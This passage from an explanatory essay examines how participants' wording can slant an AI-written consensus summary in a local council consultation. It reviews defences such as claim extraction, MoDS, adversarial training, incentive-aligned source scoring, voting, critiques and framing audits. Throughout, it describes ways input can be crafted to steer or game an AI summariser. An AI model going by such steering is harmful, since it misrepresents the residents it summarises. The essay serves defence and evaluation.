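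### Reducing each text to a position and claims

The council could also remove most of the original wording before the text reaches the summariser. A second model would turn each paragraph into a position and a list of claims under the author's name, such as "Ben: for the closure. Traffic frightens him when his children walk to school." The defence that Gudiño and colleagues tested against injections includes a similar step. The summariser would then receive five lists in much the same style, so it would be less likely to favour calm writing over heated writing, or Carol's clear paragraph over Ewan's muddled one.

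However, the second model still reads Ben's original paragraph and might write "Ben: for giving the high street back to people." The phrase would then reach the summariser in what looks like a plain record of his views. Liu's experiment with slanted news articles is a reason not to rely on this step alone.

It would help if the council fixed the proposal's name before anyone writes. It could ask residents on both sides to approve "closing the high street to cars" and require every list to use that name. No name is perfectly neutral, but everyone's arguments would at least use the same one. Presuppositions are harder to standardise, but if a list stated Ben's as claims under his name, Asha could dispute them.

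Residents could check their own lists for mistakes. Asha would probably notice if her list contained only "concerned about trade", though very few people on HABERMOLT revised what an agent had written for them. But Ben has no reason to object to a list that keeps his phrase, so someone who disagrees with him should check it too.

### Giving each text a turn to speak

A model that reads many documents in a single prompt can overlook some of them. Balepur, Siu and colleagues (2025), in *MoDS*, split the work between several copies of a model, on the pattern of a panel discussion:

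1. A planner reads extracts from all the documents and chooses topics.
2. For each topic, a moderator picks the relevant documents and writes a question suited to each.
3. A separate "speaker" for each chosen document finds its three most relevant passages and uses them to list points for and against.
4. The system collects these points in an outline and writes the summary from it, with citations.

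They tested this with GPT-4 on 473 yes-or-no questions, such as whether fires benefit forests. Each question came with about ten documents that disagreed about the answer. Coverage was the share of documents that a text cited. For balance, they measured how far the cited documents were from an even split between yes and no (a Kullback–Leibler divergence, where 0 is perfectly even). These are the results for single paragraphs in three-paragraph summaries on one of the two datasets:

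| Method | Coverage | Distance from an even split |
|---|---|---|
| All documents in one prompt | 26% | 0.38 |
| Summarise each document, then combine | 37% | 0.31 |
| Update the draft one document at a time | 42% | 0.28 |
| MoDS | 61% | 0.17 |

Across all tests, MoDS improved on the next-best method by an average of 38% in paragraph coverage and 48% in closeness to an even split. On this dataset, whole summaries made by summarising each document separately and then combining the results were about as balanced as those from MoDS. In a separate evaluation by 76 people on the same dataset, MoDS paragraphs scored 3.93 out of 5 for balance, compared with 2.65 for those from the single prompt.

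The separate speakers matter most. When one prompt handled all the extracts instead, the share of documents covered under each topic in the outline fell from 79% to 47%. When every speaker answered on every topic, with no moderator choosing speakers, the share rose to 85%. A council with five residents could easily do the same, and then no moderator could decide that Carol had nothing relevant to contribute.

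But MoDS balances whose views the summary cites, not the wording of those views. This summary gets a perfect balance score because it cites two residents on each side: "Giving the street back would make it safer (Ben) and could work with buses (Dev), but it could cost trade (Asha) and cut some people off from the chemist (Carol)."

The method could even spread Ben's phrase. The planner works from word-for-word extracts, so it might choose "giving the street back" as a topic. The moderator might then ask Asha's speaker how giving the street back would affect her bakery, and the speaker could repeat the phrase in the points it lists. Balepur and colleagues also found that speakers correctly labelled which side a point supported only 80% of the time, so some of Asha's points could end up on Ben's side of the outline.

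### Training against small changes

*AdvSumm* tries to make the summariser itself less sensitive to its input. It applies to models with two parts, an encoder that turns the text into numbers and a decoder that writes a summary from them. During training, an extra component alters the numbers in the direction that most increases the model's error:

e′ = e + ε · sgn(∂L/∂e)

Here e stands for the encoder's numbers, L for the error compared with a reference summary, and ε for the size of the change. The sgn function keeps only the direction of each change. The model then learns to write the same reference summary from the altered numbers. In principle this targets the right weakness, because Ben exploits a summariser's sensitivity to wording.

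The researchers tested two fairly small models, BART-large and Flan-T5 base. For political framing, they trained them on 2,453 sets of left-leaning, right-leaning and centrist news articles, each with a neutral summary. They measured the result by adding up scores for emotionally charged words:

| Model | Charged-word score before | After | Overlap with reference summary before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
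| BART-large | 2.09 | 0.92 | 45.9 | 43.0 |
| Flan-T5 base | 3.26 | 0.84 | 44.8 | 41.1 |

With a change ten times as large, Flan-T5's charged-word score fell further, to 0.45, but overlap with the reference summaries dropped sharply, to 14.5. Like other measures based on word lists, the charged-word score would also miss the slant in Ben's phrase. The score is a total, so a summary can score lower just by containing less.

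A second experiment was closer to a test of framing. Researchers changed the name in a biography but kept the other details, then counted how often the summary included an invented nationality to match the name. The training reduced this rate from 5.6% to 1.8% for BART, while Flan-T5 stayed below 1% throughout. The same design would work with reworded arguments, but the researchers didn't try this. A small change to the encoder's numbers may not correspond to any rewording a resident would make.

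Most current chatbots have no separate encoder, and the study left such models to future work. A council that rents a commercial model couldn't retrain it this way in any case. It could give the model new instructions instead, but Alessa and colleagues found that these can make other biases worse.

### Rewarding informative agreement

Jiang, Feng and Mehta (2025), in *Incentive-Aligned Multi-Source LLM Summaries*, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, try to make manipulation unprofitable. Their method, Truthful Text Summarization, is for search engines, where websites compete to appear in AI-written answers. It has four steps:

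1. The system drafts a summary and splits it into single claims. It judges each source only on claims from a draft that left that source out, so a website can't choose its own test.
2. A model records whether each source supports, contradicts or doesn't address each claim.
3. Each source receives a score for how informatively it agrees with the others.
4. The system removes sources with low scores and writes the final summary from the rest.

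For each pair of sources, the score is

agreement on the same claim − agreement across two different claims

averaged over all the claims. Agreement counts as 1 if both sources support or both contradict, and as 0 otherwise. The subtraction removes agreement that comes from habit. Two websites that contradict everything agree on every claim, but they would also "agree" if the system compared their answers to different claims, so their score is 0. When Jiang and colleagues added four such websites to a test, a majority-based score rewarded them, while their own score stayed near zero.

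In the simplest case, the average score for sources i and j is

2π(1 − π) · αᵢαⱼ · ηᵢηⱼ

where π is the share of claims that are true, α is how often a source takes a side, and η is how much more often it supports true claims than false ones. Misreporting what it knows can only lower a source's η. Jiang and colleagues prove that, with enough claims, no strategy beats checking the facts and reporting them honestly, and that reporting without regard to the facts does strictly worse.

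The proof assumes that every claim is either true or false, that the claims are independent of one another, and that sources don't copy each other's mistakes. The other sources must also be informative on average, and the model must read each source's stance correctly.

In tests, the method raised the share of correct answers from 25% to 72% on one set of questions and from 16% to 77% on another. The conditions were favourable. A model had written the seven sources for each question from the reference answer, and five of the seven were correct, so agreement among the sources was a good guide to the truth.

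It is a poor guide to opinions. Honest residents can disagree about closing the high street however carefully they check the facts. The system would judge Carol on claims from the other four residents' paragraphs, none of which mentions the chemist. If she takes no side on those claims, her α and her score are both 0. The threshold in the experiments was 0.06, so the system would leave her out of the summary for raising a problem nobody else had noticed. Someone who consistently disagreed with the rest would usually score below zero.

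A campaign might do better. Ten neighbours working from the same template would support and contradict the same specific claims, so the subtraction wouldn't cancel their agreement, and the guarantee wouldn't cover them because they copied the template.

Ben's score depends only on which claims he supports or contradicts, so "closing the street" and "giving the street back" score the same. If he passes the threshold, the summariser gets his whole paragraph. The method might still be useful for facts that several residents can check, such as how many parking spaces the street has. It couldn't confirm what share of Asha's customers come by car, since only she is likely to know.

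### Voting on candidates

Residents can also protect themselves by voting on the finished text. Suppose they choose between these two statements:

- **Plain:** "Residents could support a trial closure of the high street to cars if buses and disabled visitors keep their access."
- **Tilted:** "Residents could support a trial of giving the high street back to people if buses and disabled visitors keep their access."

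| | Asha | Ben | Carol | Dev | Ewan | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | ✓ | | ✓ | | ✓ | 3 |
| Tilted | | ✓ | | ✓ | | 2 |

The plain statement wins by three votes to two, but only because Ewan noticed the phrase and disliked it. If the tilted statement also included a promise to monitor traffic on nearby streets, Ewan would have a good reason to vote for it, and it would win. People vote on whole statements, so one with a slanted phrase can win because it is better in other ways.

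If both statements contained "giving the street back", no vote could remove it. If each draft has a 90% chance of including Ben's phrase, the chance that all sixteen include it is 0.9¹⁶, or about 19%. At 99% per draft, it is 85%. A draft that leaves the phrase out still has to be good enough to win. Choosing the draft that covers the most arguments, as in the reranking method, has the same limit.

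Tessler and colleagues note that the Habermas Machine only prevented identical drafts and had no mechanism to make the drafts represent different views. They suggest that drafts should explore different framings and compromises. The council could do this by generating some drafts from the plain lists of claims instead of the original paragraphs, so residents would have at least a few drafts without Ben's wording.

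The machine's reward model would also have to predict from Asha's paragraph about her bakery that she would dislike the word "back". Tessler and colleagues propose letting participants see and correct their predicted rankings. This would help Asha if one of the drafts she saw was plainly worded.

### Critiques

A critique gives Asha more power than a vote does, because she can ask for wording that isn't in any draft. The Habermas Machine also over-weighted minority opinions after critiques, which might help her get the phrase removed if she is in the minority.

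A strategic critic could use the same tendency. Someone in the minority could save a demand for the critique round, where it might carry more weight, and someone in the majority could pose as an overlooked dissenter. Critics also see the statement, so they can target a single word. Ben could write that "closure" makes the plan sound like a loss and that "giving the street back" would be fairer. His complaint would look much like Asha's about his phrase, and the machine has no independent test for which wording is neutral.

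Nobody has tested whether strategic critiques receive the same extra weight as sincere ones. Participants vote again after the revision, which gives the others a chance to reject Ben's change. Tessler and colleagues warn that repeat users may learn to manipulate the system, and call for researchers to attack it deliberately to find out how.

In *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, Zaghouani (2026) proposes a more precise form of critique. Participants could challenge any clause that misrepresented what they wrote, and the system would offer two or three alternative wordings. Each person would get three challenges per round, and up to two more if their group had little representation in the statement. The extra challenges could help Carol, but they would also reward people for appearing under-represented. Zaghouani hasn't yet tested the proposal.

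### The Democracy Levels assessment

*Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Democracy Levels, a scale from 0 to 5 for how much power an authority hands to a democratic process. At level 1 the process only informs the authority's decision, while from level 3 up its decisions are binding. A separate checklist helps judge whether a process is good enough for the power it receives, and the paper partly completes it for the Habermas Machine as an example.

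The example describes the machine's robustness as "not fully tested". It suggests that critiques may offer some protection, because participants can challenge a statement and have it revised. But it also says that someone with a very extreme opinion might influence the model more than others, and that participants could skew the outcome by misrepresenting their views. It lists coordinated biased input as another weakness and finds few safeguards against attacks. These are expert judgements rather than test results, and Michiel Bakker, one of the paper's authors, helped to develop the machine.

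Critiques may help with slant that participants notice, but a successful framing manipulation seems neutral to them. The warning about insincere input doesn't cover Ben either, because he means what he writes.

The levels help in deciding how much protection a process needs. If the statement only informs the councillors, they can still read the five paragraphs before they decide, but if they have promised to carry it out, its wording could shape the policy. Ovadya and colleagues warn against giving more power to a process that isn't robust. Their checklist also covers whether a process can withstand false claims of manipulation. Asha might accuse Ben of rigging a statement that his wording hardly affected, and the council would need evidence to answer her.

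### Removing and rewording each contribution

The council could get that evidence by rerunning the summariser with one contribution changed at a time. In one version of this, which Zaghouani calls "knockout regeneration", the system removes a contribution, rewrites the relevant part of the statement, and measures the difference. He also proposes replacing contributions with paraphrases to check that the system still traces each clause to the same people.

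To test for framing, the council would generate the statement from the original paragraphs, then with each resident's paragraph removed, and then with each one in neutral wording. It would average the lean of about 50 statements for each version. With invented figures, the original statements have an average lean of 0.20, and the other versions look like this:

| Contribution | Lean when removed | Lean when reworded | Total effect | Effect of wording |
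|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben | −0.05 | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.14 |
| Asha | 0.38 | 0.21 | −0.18 | −0.01 |
| Carol | 0.30 | 0.20 | −0.10 | 0.00 |

The total effect is the original lean minus the lean without the paragraph. Ben's total of 0.25 isn't suspicious in itself, because removing one of the closure's only two supporters should move the statement against it. But the last column shows that Ben's wording accounts for 0.14 of that total, while rewording Asha's and Carol's paragraphs changed almost nothing. The council should repeat the comparison for Ben's paragraph with fresh statements and more than one neutral version before relying on the result.

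For five residents, the audit needs 550 statements, 50 for each of eleven versions. For 11,000 submissions, as in Canada's AI consultation, it would need more than a million statements. Zaghouani estimates a total computing cost of about $800 for 50,000 participants, but that doesn't include repeating every version 50 times. A large consultation could instead start from the finished statement, look for distinctive phrases that only one side used, and test the submissions that contain them.

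The audit should test similar submissions together. If ten neighbours all write "giving the street back", removing or rewording one of their paragraphs may change nothing, because the other nine still contain the phrase. Only rewording all ten would reveal the phrase's effect. The council also can't ask residents to vote on hundreds of statements, so the audit covers only the steps a machine performs.

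The audit underestimates Ben's effect if the neutral version of his paragraph keeps part of his slant. It also misses any facts he left out and any slant in the council's own question or prompt.

The council can act on the result without accusing Ben of anything. It could publish a statement based on the neutral version of his paragraph, or keep his phrase and attribute it to one resident. Either way, it should show residents the change and let them object, because the council would now be choosing the words.
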